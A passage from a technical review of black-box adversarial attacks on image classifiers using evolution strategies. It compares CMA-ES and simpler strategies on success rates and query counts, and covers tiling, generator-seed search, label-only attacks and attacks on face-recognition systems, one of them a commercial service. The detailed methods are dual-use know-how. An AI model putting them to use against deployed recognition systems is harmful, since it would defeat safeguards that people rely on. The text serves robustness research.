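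Tiling therefore works only if neighbouring pixels mostly have similar slopes. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) attribute this pattern to nearby pixels in a photograph being similar. They checked for this pattern in 5,000 ImageNet photographs by averaging the gradient within tiles and comparing the result with the original gradient.

In another of their experiments, they changed each pixel value by 0.05 in a single step, matching the sign of the true gradient for a random 20% of the values and choosing the other signs at random. This fooled the classifier on more than 60% of photographs, although only about 60% of all the signs were right. It may therefore be enough for a modest majority of the signs within each tile to agree.

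They also ran a gradient-estimation attack both with and without tiles. Under an L∞ limit, tiles cut the attack's failure rate on Inception-v3 from 11.6% to 4.6% and its average number of queries from 1,781 to 1,117. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the tiles, although the attack was not an evolution strategy.

Tiling also makes random noise change the loss more. When independent noise with σ = 0.05 is added to each pixel in the small picture, many of the effects cancel, and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.41. Adding a single random value to all the pixels in each tile, with the same σ, raises that standard deviation to 0.60.

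Meunier and colleagues found that a single random perturbation, with every tile set to +ε or −ε, often fools a network without any search. The same number of tiles worked best for all three networks and all the noise strengths they tried. They then used tiles with full CMA-ES and reached a 99.2% success rate in one of the tests compared in the next section.

### Enlarging a small perturbation

Tiling is a special case of a more general method, in which the program searches for a small perturbation z and enlarges it to the size of the image:

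δ = Uz

Here U is a fixed matrix with one column for each of the n variables. If the samples of z have covariance C, those of δ have covariance UCUᵀ. Neighbouring pixels are therefore correlated from the first sample, and the search uses no queries to learn this correlation. However, δ can only be a linear combination of the n columns of U.

Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies each value of z to the closest pixels, which produces tiles. Bilinear interpolation blends the surrounding values instead. If two neighbouring grid values are 0.04 and −0.04 and have to cover four pixels in a row, the two methods give:

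- nearest-neighbour: 0.040, 0.040, −0.040, −0.040
- bilinear: 0.040, 0.013, −0.013, −0.040

Bilinear interpolation avoids hard edges and suits a gradient that varies smoothly across the picture. *QEBA* (2020) uses it on the grounds that gradients are similar at nearby pixels. Under an L∞ limit, however, the blended pixels change by less than the limit allows, whereas nearest-neighbour interpolation can change every pixel by the full amount.

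*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reduces the number of variables in a different way for each norm. It uses nearest-neighbour interpolation for L∞ limits. For L2 limits, it searches the low frequencies of a Fourier transform, which describe a perturbation as a sum of broad waves.

Some evidence suggests that plain copying, or nearest-neighbour interpolation, works well. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) compared several methods on handwritten digits and found that it did better than bilinear interpolation and the smoother bicubic interpolation. Duwe and colleagues also found that it did slightly better overall in their label-only attack.

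### What a coarser grid costs in distortion

Searching over fewer variables is easier, but it can exclude the closest adversarial image. In the 4 × 4 example, suppose the attack succeeds once the loss has fallen by 1.0. The table gives the smallest perturbation that achieves this for each norm.

| Search | Variables | Smallest L∞ norm | Smallest L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pixels | 16 | 0.033 | 0.123 |
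| Tiles of 2 × 2 | 4 | 0.050 | 0.167 |
| One tile for the whole picture | 1 | 0.250 | 1.000 |

Tiles of 2 × 2 raise the smallest L2 norm by a factor of 1.35, and a single tile raises it by a factor of eight. When the loss is close to linear, this factor is 1 divided by the cosine of the angle between the tile-averaged gradient and the true gradient, which is 0.74 for the 2 × 2 tiles. The cosine that Ilyas and colleagues measured on photographs therefore gives the factor by which tiling increases L2 distortion.

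Random combinations of pixels provide a baseline. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that for a linear classifier with N inputs, restricting the search to a random n-dimensional subspace raises the L2 norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the classification by a factor of about √(N/n). Keeping 1% of the dimensions makes the norm ten times larger, and keeping 768 out of 150,528 makes it 14 times larger. According to the paper, even a perturbation ten times larger may be invisible in a detailed photograph, because the smallest perturbation in the full space is so small.

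Tiles should do better than random combinations where neighbouring slopes agree. In the example, the tiles give a factor of 1.35, while the formula gives 2 for four random variables. But a single tile gives a factor of 8, compared with 4 for one random variable, because averaging over the whole picture cancels most of the slopes. Tiles can therefore be worse than random combinations past a certain size.

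These figures are for the best perturbation each search could reach, which it may not find. With a few thousand queries, a search over separate pixels may stop far from its optimum and end with more distortion than a tiled search. A finer grid is worthwhile only with enough queries to search it well.

Another option is to improve U. *ZOBA* (2026) looks for one perturbation that works on many handwritten 4s, using 100 variables for 784 pixels. An inner search chooses z to lower the classifier's average confidence in the correct label, while an outer search adjusts U to reduce the average distortion. Neither search is an evolution strategy. U alone has 78,400 entries, and searching over that many is easier to justify when many images share the perturbation than for a single image.

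### Attacking only part of the image

The subspace activation evolution strategy, introduced in *SA-ES* (2022), attacks one region of the image and leaves most of the background unchanged. As Duwe and colleagues describe it, the program smooths the image, turns its red channel into a map of ones and zeros, and selects the largest patch of ones, which must measure at least 8 × 8 pixels. It then searches for changes to all three colour channels within that patch.

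Restricting the region reduces the number of variables by about 43%. For the large photograph, that still leaves about 86,000 variables, and a full C would take 29 GB, so the search still needs a diagonal matrix or something similar. Tiles 14 pixels wide shrink C far more, because they reduce the number of variables 196-fold.

The method assumes that the patch contains the pixels that matter most to the classifier. *SA-ES* reports finding "perturbation-sensitive regions", but the selection Duwe and colleagues describe uses only the image's red values and doesn't query the classifier. This selection could easily miss a dark or blue object against a bright background.

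With a linear loss, a poorly chosen region increases the distortion needed to change the loss by a given amount. If the gradient is spread evenly over the image, limiting the changes to 57% of it raises the smallest L2 norm by about a third and the smallest L∞ norm by three quarters. If the region contains 90% of the gradient's squared length, the L2 norm rises by only 5%.

### Searching the input of an image generator

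A generative model is a network trained to turn a list of random numbers, called a latent vector or seed, into a realistic picture. An attacker can search for a latent vector z whose picture G(z) fools the classifier. The latent vector often contains far fewer numbers than the picture has pixel values, but not always. Every candidate looks more or less like the generator's training pictures, whereas most random pixel changes look like noise.

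Kotyan, Mao and Vargas (2024), in *EvoSeed*, applied CMA-ES to the seed of a diffusion model trained on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. They asked the model for a particular class, such as "horse", and drew a random seed. CMA-ES then searched for a change to the seed that would lower the classifier's confidence in "horse". The limit ε applied to the change in each number in the seed, not to the pixels. Each run used 28 candidates per generation for up to 100 generations, or at most 2,800 queries, and stopped at the first misclassified picture.

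A diffusion model of this kind starts from noise with the same dimensions as the picture, so the seed had 3,072 numbers. Searching over seeds made the candidates more realistic but did not reduce the number of variables. The search began with σ = 1, so at ε = 0.1 about 92% of the initial changes fell outside the limit and the program clipped them to it.

Kotyan and colleagues tested two diffusion models against four classifiers, with 1,000 pictures for each model-classifier pair. The table gives the range across the eight pairs. SSIM here compares each picture with the one from the unaltered seed. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far a set of pictures departs from real ones, and was 31 to 32 for pictures from unaltered seeds.

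| Limit ε on the seed | Success rate | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63.7–83.3% | 0.82–0.91 | 34.8–42.6 |
| 0.2 | 86.3–96.1% | 0.79–0.86 | 37.1–44.2 |
| 0.3 | 92.4–98.5% | 0.76–0.82 | 39.0–45.6 |

The classifiers already mislabelled 3% to 6% of the pictures from unaltered seeds, so a few percentage points of each success rate may not come from the search. Two of the classifiers had been trained to resist small pixel changes, and *EvoSeed* fooled these more often than the others. Kotyan and colleagues suggest this is because the training used a slightly different distribution of pictures. Another likely reason is that a small change to the seed alters the pixels by more than these classifiers had learned to resist.

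A random search with ε = 0.1 succeeded on 40% to 57% of pictures, but SSIM fell below 0.3 and the colours drifted towards white. This is odd, because independent random shifts within the limit should alter the seed less than changes that are mostly at the limit. The program may have added one random number to the whole seed, which would move every entry in the same direction. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that CMA-ES produced the better pictures.

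It is also uncertain whether a misclassified picture still showed a horse. Kotyan and colleagues blame the classifiers rather than the generator, arguing that every classifier would give the same label to a picture that really showed another animal. Pictures made to fool the standard classifier at ε = 0.3 support this, since they fooled the other three only 14% to 19% of the time. Pictures made to fool one of the robust classifiers fooled the others 34% to 69% of the time, so some of those may really have shown another animal.

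In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025), Nesmachnow and Toutouh searched much shorter vectors, the latent vectors of generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator trains against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the generator's pictures from real ones. The latent vectors had 100 numbers for handwritten digits and 80 for CIFAR-10 pictures. At that length, a full covariance matrix C would take at most 40 KB, but they used a genetic algorithm with two-point crossover and random mutations instead of CMA-ES.

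They tried two objectives, neither of which had a distortion penalty. Written so that lower is better, they are:

- F₁ = p_first
- F₂ = (p_first − p_second) + p_correct

where p_first and p_second are the classifier's two highest probabilities and p_correct is the probability of the class requested from the generator. Both objectives reward hesitation as well as error. A picture labelled wrongly with 99% confidence has an F₂ of about 0.98. One labelled correctly with 50%, just ahead of a rival with 49%, has an F₂ of 0.51 and ranks higher, although it is not a successful attack.

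With F₂, 35% of the digit pictures and 75% of the CIFAR-10 pictures fooled the classifier, compared with 24% and 58% with F₁. These are percentages of all the pictures generated, and a run that has found one successful vector can go on producing similar ones. The percentages are therefore not comparable with the *EvoSeed* results, which count the share of runs that succeeded. The number of successful pictures also varied widely between classes. With F₂, the search produced 108,399 for the digit 3 but only 1,698 for the digit 9.

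A simple local search with the same number of evaluations found only 22% fewer successful digit pictures and 27% fewer successful CIFAR-10 pictures than the genetic algorithm, so much of the genetic algorithm's success probably came from the search space. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could classify all the generated pictures correctly, but they do not describe how anyone rated them. Their pictures have no original x, so, like the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, they fall outside the definition of adversarial images used here.

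### Why a pixel penalty changes its meaning

With tiles, distances in the search space convert exactly into distances between pictures. If the tiles are k pixels wide, the L2 norm of δ is always k times that of z, so an attacker can adjust β once and keep it. A generator has no fixed conversion rate. For a small change η to the latent vector,

G(z + η) − G(z) ≈ Jη

where J is the table of slopes of every pixel with respect to every latent number. J depends on z and stretches some directions much more than others.

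Suppose one latent number moves the 40-pixel stroke from the previous section sideways and another darkens it. Changing the first number by 0.1 moves the stroke by one pixel, which gives the same L2 norm of 6.3 as before. Changing the second by 0.1 darkens the stroke by 0.05, which gives an L2 norm of 0.32. The two pictures are equally close to the original in latent space, but the one with the moved stroke is 20 times further away in pixel space.

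A penalty on η is the same for these changes. A penalty on the pixels, which the attacker can compute without extra queries, is 20 times larger for the sideways move, although a reader would hardly notice that move. A value of β chosen for a pixel search therefore doesn't help in choosing one for a penalty on η. Even when the penalty is on the pixels, the same β favours different changes than it would in a pixel search, because the generator determines which changes are available.

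Attacking a real photograph is also difficult because the generator may not be able to reproduce it exactly. On a handwritten digit, a root mean squared error of 0.05 per pixel gives an L2 norm of 1.4 before the attack changes anything. That is about as large as the whole perturbation in the 2019 test of CMA-ES on digits.

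## How evolution strategies compare when class probabilities are visible

When class probabilities are visible, CMA-ES, natural evolution strategies and the (1+1)-ES can all rank or weight their candidates by the classifier's loss. Published comparisons mostly find that CMA-ES fools the classifier on the largest share of images, but they differ on how large its lead is. Much of the difference comes from how each study set up the simpler methods and counted queries.

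### CMA-ES against two simpler strategies

Qiu and colleagues tested the three strategies on VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, ImageNet classifiers from 2014 and 2015. Each search had 3,072 variables, one for each of three colours in a 32 × 32 grid of tiles, and used up to 10,000 queries per image. The objective was cross-entropy without a distortion penalty, and an L∞ limit ε kept the changes small. CMA-ES had a population of 25. The table gives the success rates of untargeted attacks on ResNet-50.

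| ε | (1+1)-ES | Natural evolution strategy | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% |
| 0.03 | 48.6% | 71.0% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.07 | 86.4% | 96.6% | 100% |
| 0.09 | 95.3% | 98.9% | 100% |

The three strategies ranked in the same order on the other two networks, which Qiu and colleagues tested only at ε = 0.05. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, CMA-ES succeeded on 77.1% of images, the (1+1)-ES on 6.2% and the natural evolution strategy on 4.2%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a population helps CMA-ES explore, but say this needs more investigation.

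The natural evolution strategy's result is weak evidence because the strategy ran with a population of one. Each sample moves the mean toward itself in proportion to its loss. Suppose the correct label's loss, which the attack tries to raise, is 2.0 at the mean, and a sample raises or lowers it by 0.1. A good sample then has a weight of 2.1 and a bad one 1.9, so the mean moves toward either by almost the same amount. Mirrored pairs would cancel the shared 2.0, but that requires at least two samples.

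The method does much better with 50 samples per step. Roith and colleagues used it at ε = 0.05 and fooled Inception-v3 on 98.4% of images within 10,000 queries, compared with 86.9% in the 2021 test. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with a limit of 100,000 queries, it succeeded 99.2% of the time, and half of the successful attacks took no more than 5,305 queries. Qiu and colleagues don't state ε for their targeted test, so a smaller ε in that test may account for part of the difference.

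The (1+1)-ES also did better in Meunier and colleagues' attack on Inception-v3, which used ε = 0.05 and the tanh substitution. Their ordinary (1+1)-ES succeeded on 92.8% of images, compared with 69.5% for Qiu and colleagues' version on the same network. CMA-ES scored almost the same in both studies, at 99.2% and 98.9%.

Clipping may explain this. Qiu and colleagues drew their starting values from a standard normal distribution. At ε = 0.05, 96% of such values fall outside the ±ε limit, and their typical magnitude is about 13 times ε. If the program kept the unclipped values, most tiles in the (1+1)-ES would be stuck at +ε or −ε once σ had shrunk. CMA-ES should be less affected, because averaging several steps keeps its mean closer to zero, so its samples continue to include both signs.

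### Why average query counts mislead

Meunier and colleagues gave each method 10,000 queries per image and attacked 10,000 photographs that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. They used grids of 30 or 50 tiles per side. They ran the (1+1)-ES both with normally distributed steps and with the Cauchy steps described earlier. The "parsimonious" attack sets each change to +ε or −ε and searches for the best combination.

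The published means and medians evidently cover only successful attacks, since random search failed on 62% of images, yet its mean is only 527 queries. The column for all images was calculated here from the published figures, counting each failure as 10,000 queries.

| Method and tiles per side | Success | Mean, successes only | Mean, all images | Median, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, 50 | 99.2% | 630 | 705 | 259 |
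| Diagonal CMA-ES, 50 | 98.7% | 623 | 745 | 191 |
| Parsimonious attack | 98.4% | 702 | 851 | 222 |
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES, 50 | 97.3% | 510 | 766 | 63 |
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES, 30 | 95.2% | 466 | 924 | 60 |
| Ordinary (1+1)-ES, 50 | 92.8% | 661 | 1,333 | 66 |
| Random search, 50 | 38.2% | 527 | 6,381 | 5 |

CMA-ES succeeds on hard images where random search fails, but it needs many queries to do so. An average over successful attacks therefore includes these images only for CMA-ES, which makes random search appear to need fewer queries.

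Qiu and colleagues report both kinds of mean, which shows how large this effect can be. On ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, the (1+1)-ES averaged 89 queries per success and CMA-ES averaged 281. When failures count as 10,000 queries, the averages are 2,994 and 294, respectively. CMA-ES could still be just as fast as the (1+1)-ES on images that both methods solve. If it solved every image that the (1+1)-ES solved, also in 89 queries on average, it could spend about 750 queries on each additional image it solved and still average 281 per success.

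Counting queries only for successful attacks distorts the comparison even more in Roith and colleagues' one-pixel attacks on Inception-v3. They tested the Cauchy (1+1)-ES against consensus-based optimisation, in which a population drifts towards a weighted average of its members while random noise keeps it spread out. Successful attacks took an average of 32 queries with the Cauchy (1+1)-ES and 1,131 with consensus-based optimisation. But the ES succeeded on only 4.3% of images, compared with 7.5% for consensus-based optimisation, and over all images they averaged 9,571 and 9,325 queries respectively. Roith and colleagues recommend using the figures for all runs when success rates differ this much.

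However, those figures depend on the query budget. If Meunier and colleagues had allowed 100,000 queries and random search had succeeded on no more images, its average over all images would have risen from 6,381 to about 62,000. The median over all images doesn't change with the budget as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of them. A curve of success rate against queries is more useful than either, because testers can read off the result for the budget they have.

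### When random noise is enough

A very low median usually means the test was easy. On VGG-16 at ε = 0.05, all three strategies that Qiu and colleagues tested had a median of three queries. On ResNet-50, the medians were 17 for the (1+1)-ES, 19 for the natural evolution strategy and 21 for CMA-ES. CMA-ES queries 25 candidates before its first update, so it fooled the network on at least half of the images with its random starting samples. Only its results on the remaining images show how well it searches. At ε = 0.01, CMA-ES had a median of 1,276, while the other two had medians of 10,000 because they failed on more than half of the images.

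Meunier and colleagues often changed the label with a single random tiled pattern. At ε = 0.05, Inception-v3 resisted such patterns better than ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The researchers suggest that its parallel filters of several sizes weaken the effect of noise at any one scale.

Random search solved only 38% of images with 10,000 attempts per image, but half of its successes took five queries or fewer. Higher perturbation limits require even less searching. Zarzecki and Arabas attacked ImageNet photographs at ε = 0.2 with a light distortion penalty, and differential evolution succeeded on every image with a "first success" count of one. That number may count queries or rounds of 500 candidates, but in either case the attack succeeded before the algorithm had used any results to guide its search.

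The strength of the starting noise can also make one study's median query count much lower than another's. On Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05, CMA-ES needed a median of 53 queries in Qiu and colleagues' test and 259 in Meunier and colleagues'. In Qiu's test, clipping pushed almost all of the starting values to the limit. In Meunier's, which used the tanh substitution and σ = 1, the starting changes had a root mean square of only about 63% of ε. The two studies also used different image and tile sizes, so the medians don't show which implementation searches better.

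### Choosing between a simple strategy and CMA-ES

On easy attacks, a (1+1)-ES can be a better choice than CMA-ES. With 30 tiles per side, Meunier and colleagues' Cauchy version fooled VGG-16 on every image with a mean of 86 queries, while CMA-ES averaged 176 and failed on 0.1% of images. On ResNet-50, the Cauchy version averaged about 200 queries and CMA-ES about 270, with each failure counted as 10,000 queries.

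The choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of strategy. On Inception-v3, Meunier and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the gap between the correct label's probability and the highest other probability. This cut the average number of queries over all images from 766 to 463 for the Cauchy version of the (1+1)-ES, and from 705 to 548 for CMA-ES. CMA-ES still had a slightly higher success rate, 99.4% against 98.8%, but it now needed more queries on average. For an untargeted attack on an undefended network at this limit, a tester could run the (1+1)-ES first and use CMA-ES only on the images where the (1+1)-ES fails.

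CMA-ES has a clearer advantage in targeted attacks. The table shows results for Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05, with 1,000 images, 50 tiles per side for the evolution strategies and 100,000 queries per image. The discrete version of diagonal CMA-ES learned the probability of using +ε rather than −ε for each tile.

| Method | Success | Mean, successes only | Median, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 100% | 6,662 | 4,692 |
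| Parsimonious attack | 100% | 7,184 | 5,116 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 94.0% | 6,768 | 3,797 |
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES | 83.2% | 9,789 | 6,049 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, discrete | 64.2% | 8,957 | 4,619 |

The discrete version did well in untargeted attacks, with a median of 38 queries and 97.4% success, but it was the least reliable in targeted attacks. Meunier and colleagues had expected diagonal CMA-ES to suit targeted attacks because it adapts a separate scale for each variable. It had the lowest median number of queries but failed on 6% of images, all of which full CMA-ES solved.

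Learned correlations between tiles probably don't explain this difference. A grid of 50 × 50 tiles in three colours has 7,500 variables, for which the default population is 30, so an average targeted attack ended after about 220 generations. The rank-one update increases the variance along an evolution path of ordinary length by only about 0.03% per generation, so the full covariance matrix C was still close to spherical unless the mean kept moving in one direction. The diagonal version learns about 2,500 times faster and may have reduced the variance of some useful variables because of misleading early samples. The lead over the Cauchy (1+1)-ES may come mostly from averaging many candidates and adapting σ.

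Smaller limits also favour CMA-ES, though by less than the 2021 results suggest. At ε = 0.01, Meunier and colleagues fooled Inception-v3 on 80.4% of images with CMA-ES, 80.3% with the parsimonious attack and 72.1% with the Cauchy (1+1)-ES. CMA-ES beat the simple strategy by 8 percentage points here, compared with 61 on ResNet-50 in Qiu and colleagues' test.

Meunier and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network hardened by adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training data. With ε = 0.031 and a limit of 20,000 queries per image, the parsimonious attack succeeded on 42.0% of 1,000 images and CMA-ES on 40.2%. That difference of 18 images could easily be chance, but the parsimonious attack also needed fewer queries. It averaged 1,130 per success, against 1,676 for the faster of the two CMA-ES versions that reached 40.2%. Grid size affected the success rate more than the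 choice between these two methods did, since CMA-ES succeeded on 30.4% of images with 10 tiles per side and 40.2% with 20.

Both methods beat projected gradient descent, which had a 36% success rate despite having access to the network's weights. The gradient attack ran for only 20 steps, so the result is better evidence that this attack was weak than that searching without gradients has an advantage.

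### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Roith and colleagues provide the most direct recent comparison. In targeted attacks on small CIFAR-10 photographs at ε = 0.05, three methods fooled a ResNet-50 every time. The natural evolution strategy needed 1,823 queries on average, diagonal CMA-ES with the tanh substitution needed 840, and consensus-based optimisation needed 494. When diagonal CMA-ES instead cut off changes at the limit, it failed on 0.5% of images and its average over all images rose to 1,020 queries.

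The ranking changed in targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs. On Inception-v3, consensus-based optimisation failed on 3.5% of images and used more queries on average than the natural evolution strategy, which failed on 1.7%. Roith and colleagues list no failures for CMA-ES in this setting, but they copied that result from the 2019 paper instead of running the algorithm again, so the images and implementation differ.

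Square Attack, published in 2020, achieves some of the strongest results with a simple search rule. It starts with vertical stripes, then adds random squares and keeps each one that improves the loss. Roith and colleagues describe it as a kind of (1+1)-ES. On Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05, its published failure rate is 0.3% with an average of 197 queries, compared with 0.8% and 630 queries for CMA-ES in 2019. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still lists it among the most efficient attacks with score access.

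Square-shaped perturbations seem to matter more than the rule for choosing between them. Roith and colleagues first described each perturbation by the sizes and positions of 50 squares and used consensus-based optimisation to adjust them, which failed on 20.9% of images. When the algorithm instead searched the whole image, using random squares as noise, the failure rate fell to 1.2%. A comparison that gives every algorithm the same tiles and normally distributed noise may therefore leave out the most valuable improvement.

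The stripes may be less effective on newer networks. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) compared Square Attack with a new method, RIBA. Like a diagonal evolution strategy, RIBA samples from a normal distribution with a mean and a scale for each variable. It also trains a small network to predict how well a perturbation will work, and uses those predictions to update the distribution 120 times between queries. Both methods attacked Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Each test used 1,000 images, ε = 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries.

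| Network and attack | Success | Mean, successes only | Median, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Inception-v3, RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16, RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

Square Attack's median query count was three times as high on the transformer, which Krone and colleagues attribute to starting stripes designed for older kinds of network. They report in their abstract that RIBA's median query count on this network was 22.5% lower than Square Attack's, but its mean was 52% higher, so it used more queries overall. On Inception-v3, by contrast, RIBA needed more queries on typical images but averaged 2,069 on the hardest 5%, compared with 2,779 for Square Attack.

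Krone and colleagues did not test CMA-ES, so their results don't show how it would perform on a transformer. Roith and colleagues' ImageNet tests used older networks.

### One perturbation for many images

Every attack described so far sends many slightly different versions of one picture, which the classifier's owner could detect. To avoid this, *You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) uses CMA-ES to search for a universal perturbation, a single δ that works on many images, and queries each image only once.

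Each candidate is a small pattern that the program repeats across the image. For ImageNet, the pattern measures 3 × 3 pixels in three colour channels, so the search has only 27 variables and the covariance matrix C has 378 distinct entries. The program adds each candidate to a fresh batch of images, averages the resulting losses, ranks the candidates and updates CMA-ES as usual.

The ranking is noisy because each candidate is tested on different images. A weak pattern can rank first if its batch happens to contain images that the classifier was already unsure about. CMA-ES reduces the effect of this noise by using only ranks, and Willmott and colleagues note that a larger population also helps, though it requires more queries per generation.

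They compared it with a gradient-estimation method that queries each image twice, once with a trial change and once with its opposite, which cancels most of the effect of how easy the image is to attack. The table gives untargeted success rates at ε = 0.05 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs that neither search had queried. Each search could use 40,000 other photographs.

| Network | CMA-ES, one query per image | Gradient estimation, two queries per image |
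|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 61.0% | 64.6% |
| VGG-16 | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 72.4% | 64.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.0% | 45.8% |

The second method had twice as many queries, but a test on handwritten digits allows a comparison at an equal number. After 1,000 queries, CMA-ES had found a perturbation that fooled the network on 49.9% of unseen digits, and the two-query method had found one that fooled it on 88.7%. CMA-ES is therefore mainly useful here when querying the same image twice would be too risky.

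Targeted universal perturbations took far more queries. To make ResNet-50 label images as "ocarina", CMA-ES needed a 20 × 20 pattern with 1,200 variables and 40 million queries, and the resulting perturbation worked on only 20.6% of images. The two-query method reached 44.5% for the same label with a tenth as many queries. Willmott and colleagues concede that so many queries are impractical for a real attack.

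## Searching when only the label is returned

An attacker who sees only the winning label can't compute a cross-entropy loss, and all that remains of the loss is a step: the label has changed or it hasn't. Label-only attacks therefore usually minimise

F(δ) = ‖δ‖₂ + P · [label unchanged]

The bracket is 1 if the classifier still gives the correct label and 0 otherwise, and P is a very large penalty. In a targeted attack, the bracket is 1 unless the classifier gives the target label.

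Unlike β, P needs no tuning. It only has to exceed the largest possible distortion, which for a 224 × 224 colour image is √150,528, or about 388. CMA-ES uses only the candidates' ranking, so P = 1,000 has the same effect as an infinite penalty. This produces the ranking Salamati and colleagues used, which puts misclassified candidates first and orders each group from closest to the original to farthest.

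### Five candidates on one side of the boundary

This objective gives useful guidance only when a generation contains both kinds of candidate. For example, a search might draw five perturbations of a handwritten "4", with P = 1,000. The table gives F in three situations. It also shows the probabilities the classifier would have returned in the first situation, where all five images keep their label, if the search had access to scores.

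| Candidate | L2 norm | Hidden probability of "4" | F if all keep the label | F if only L changes it | F if all change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1.36 | 0.95 | 1,001.36 | 1,001.36 | 1.36 |
| J | 1.38 | 0.71 | 1,001.38 | 1,001.38 | 1.38 |
| K | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1,001.40 | 1,001.40 | 1.40 |
| L | 1.42 | 0.62 | 1,001.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| M | 1.44 | 0.83 | 1,001.44 | 1,001.44 | 1.44 |

If all five candidates keep the label, the penalty adds 1,000 to every score, so the ranking depends only on the length of the perturbation, shortest first. H ranks first, although it is the furthest from fooling the classifier, and L, the most promising, ranks fourth. CMA-ES then favours ever smaller perturbations and moves towards the unaltered image. Duwe and colleagues note that such a search is unlikely to find an adversarial image later.

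If L alone changes the label, it moves to first place and gets the largest weight in the update. If all five change the label, the order again depends only on length. This does less harm because the attacker now wants to move closer to the original, but the ranking still contains no information about where the decision boundary lies.

Some attacks use extra queries to convert labels into graded numbers. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues estimates a probability from the labels of several queries and uses these estimates in a natural evolution strategy. With typical settings of 25 queries per estimate and 40 estimates per step, each step takes 1,000 queries. The attack needed a median of 2.7 million queries, as shown in the introduction's table.

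Ray search needs fewer queries. The attacker picks a direction and uses binary search to find how far the image must move that way before its label changes. Because this distance is a number, the attacker can minimise it by adjusting the direction. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a single query to compare two directions. If the label changes at a distance of 5.0 in the old direction, the program queries the image 5.0 away in the new one. A wrong label there means that the label changes at a shorter distance in the new direction.

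The evolution strategies below mostly rank candidates by F directly, so they need samples that fall on both sides of the boundary.

### The Evolutionary Attack on face recognition

One solution is to start from an image that is already misclassified and move it towards the original. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues does this with a random walk along the decision boundary. In 2019, *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* introduced the Evolutionary Attack, which combines this approach with a (1+1)-CMA-ES, the one-parent form of the algorithm.

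To stop a system from recognising a face, the attack starts from random noise. To make the system take one person for another, it starts from a photograph of the other person. In each round it draws a random change z on a 45 × 45 grid in three colours, keeps only a twentieth of the entries, enlarges the result with bilinear interpolation and tries

δ′ = (1 − b)δ + Uz

The factor 1 − b moves the image towards the original. If the new perturbation δ′ is shorter than the current perturbation δ and the image is still misclassified, δ′ replaces δ and the program updates a diagonal covariance matrix. Otherwise it keeps δ.

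The pull is essential in high dimensions because a random step is nearly perpendicular to δ and so usually lengthens it. With 6,075 variables and a step a tenth as long as δ, only about one random step in 20,000 brings the image closer to the original. A pull of just over 0.5% of δ's length offsets the lengthening from a perpendicular step of that size. Without a pull, much shorter steps would reduce the distance more often, but each would reduce it very little.

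The attack sets σ to 1% of the current distance and adapts b with the one-fifth success rule. For example, b grows by 35% if half of recent attempts succeed and shrinks by 18% if none do.

The developers tested the attack on three face-recognition networks. The table shows results for 500 pairs of photographs on one of them, SphereFace. The goal was to stop the network from matching two pictures of the same person. Mean squared pixel error is given in units of 0.00001, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

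| Queries | Boundary Attack | Ray search | Evolutionary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,300 | 1,200 | 160 |
| 5,000 | 930 | 290 | 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 130 | 3.4 |
| 100,000 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 1.3 |

At 5,000 queries, the Evolutionary Attack's error is about 30 times smaller than the next best attack's, or between five and six times smaller in L2 norm. By 100,000 queries, the Boundary Attack has almost caught up, so the Evolutionary Attack reduces the number of queries more than it improves the final image.

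Covariance adaptation contributed little to the improvement over the Boundary Attack. In a separate test with 10,000 queries and no coarse grid, the error was 0.00026 with a fixed spherical distribution and 0.00024 with the adapted diagonal. Choosing which entries to change lowered it to 0.00017, and the full attack with the grid reached 0.000034. Even the spherical version had a lower error than the Boundary Attack's 0.00070, so most of the improvement seems to come from the pull and the smaller search space.

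The developers also attacked a commercial face-verification service run by Tencent, using ten pairs of photographs and 10,000 queries per pair. The service returned a similarity score, which they reduced to a yes or no. Their attack's average error was 0.0025, compared with 0.016 for the Boundary Attack. An error of 0.0025 means a typical change of 5% of the brightness range, much larger than in the laboratory tests.

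The Evolutionary Attack is no longer competitive in published comparisons. Xu and colleagues ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against Inception-v4, and it reached a mean L2 norm of 10.84 after 10,000 queries. HopSkipJump, an attack from 2020, reached 11.65. QEBA, which runs HopSkipJump in a smaller search space, reached 3.66, and Xu and colleagues' own ray search, also in a smaller space, reached 3.92. But they list the Evolutionary Attack as running without dimension reduction, so the test may have left out the attack's most useful part.

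### EvolBA

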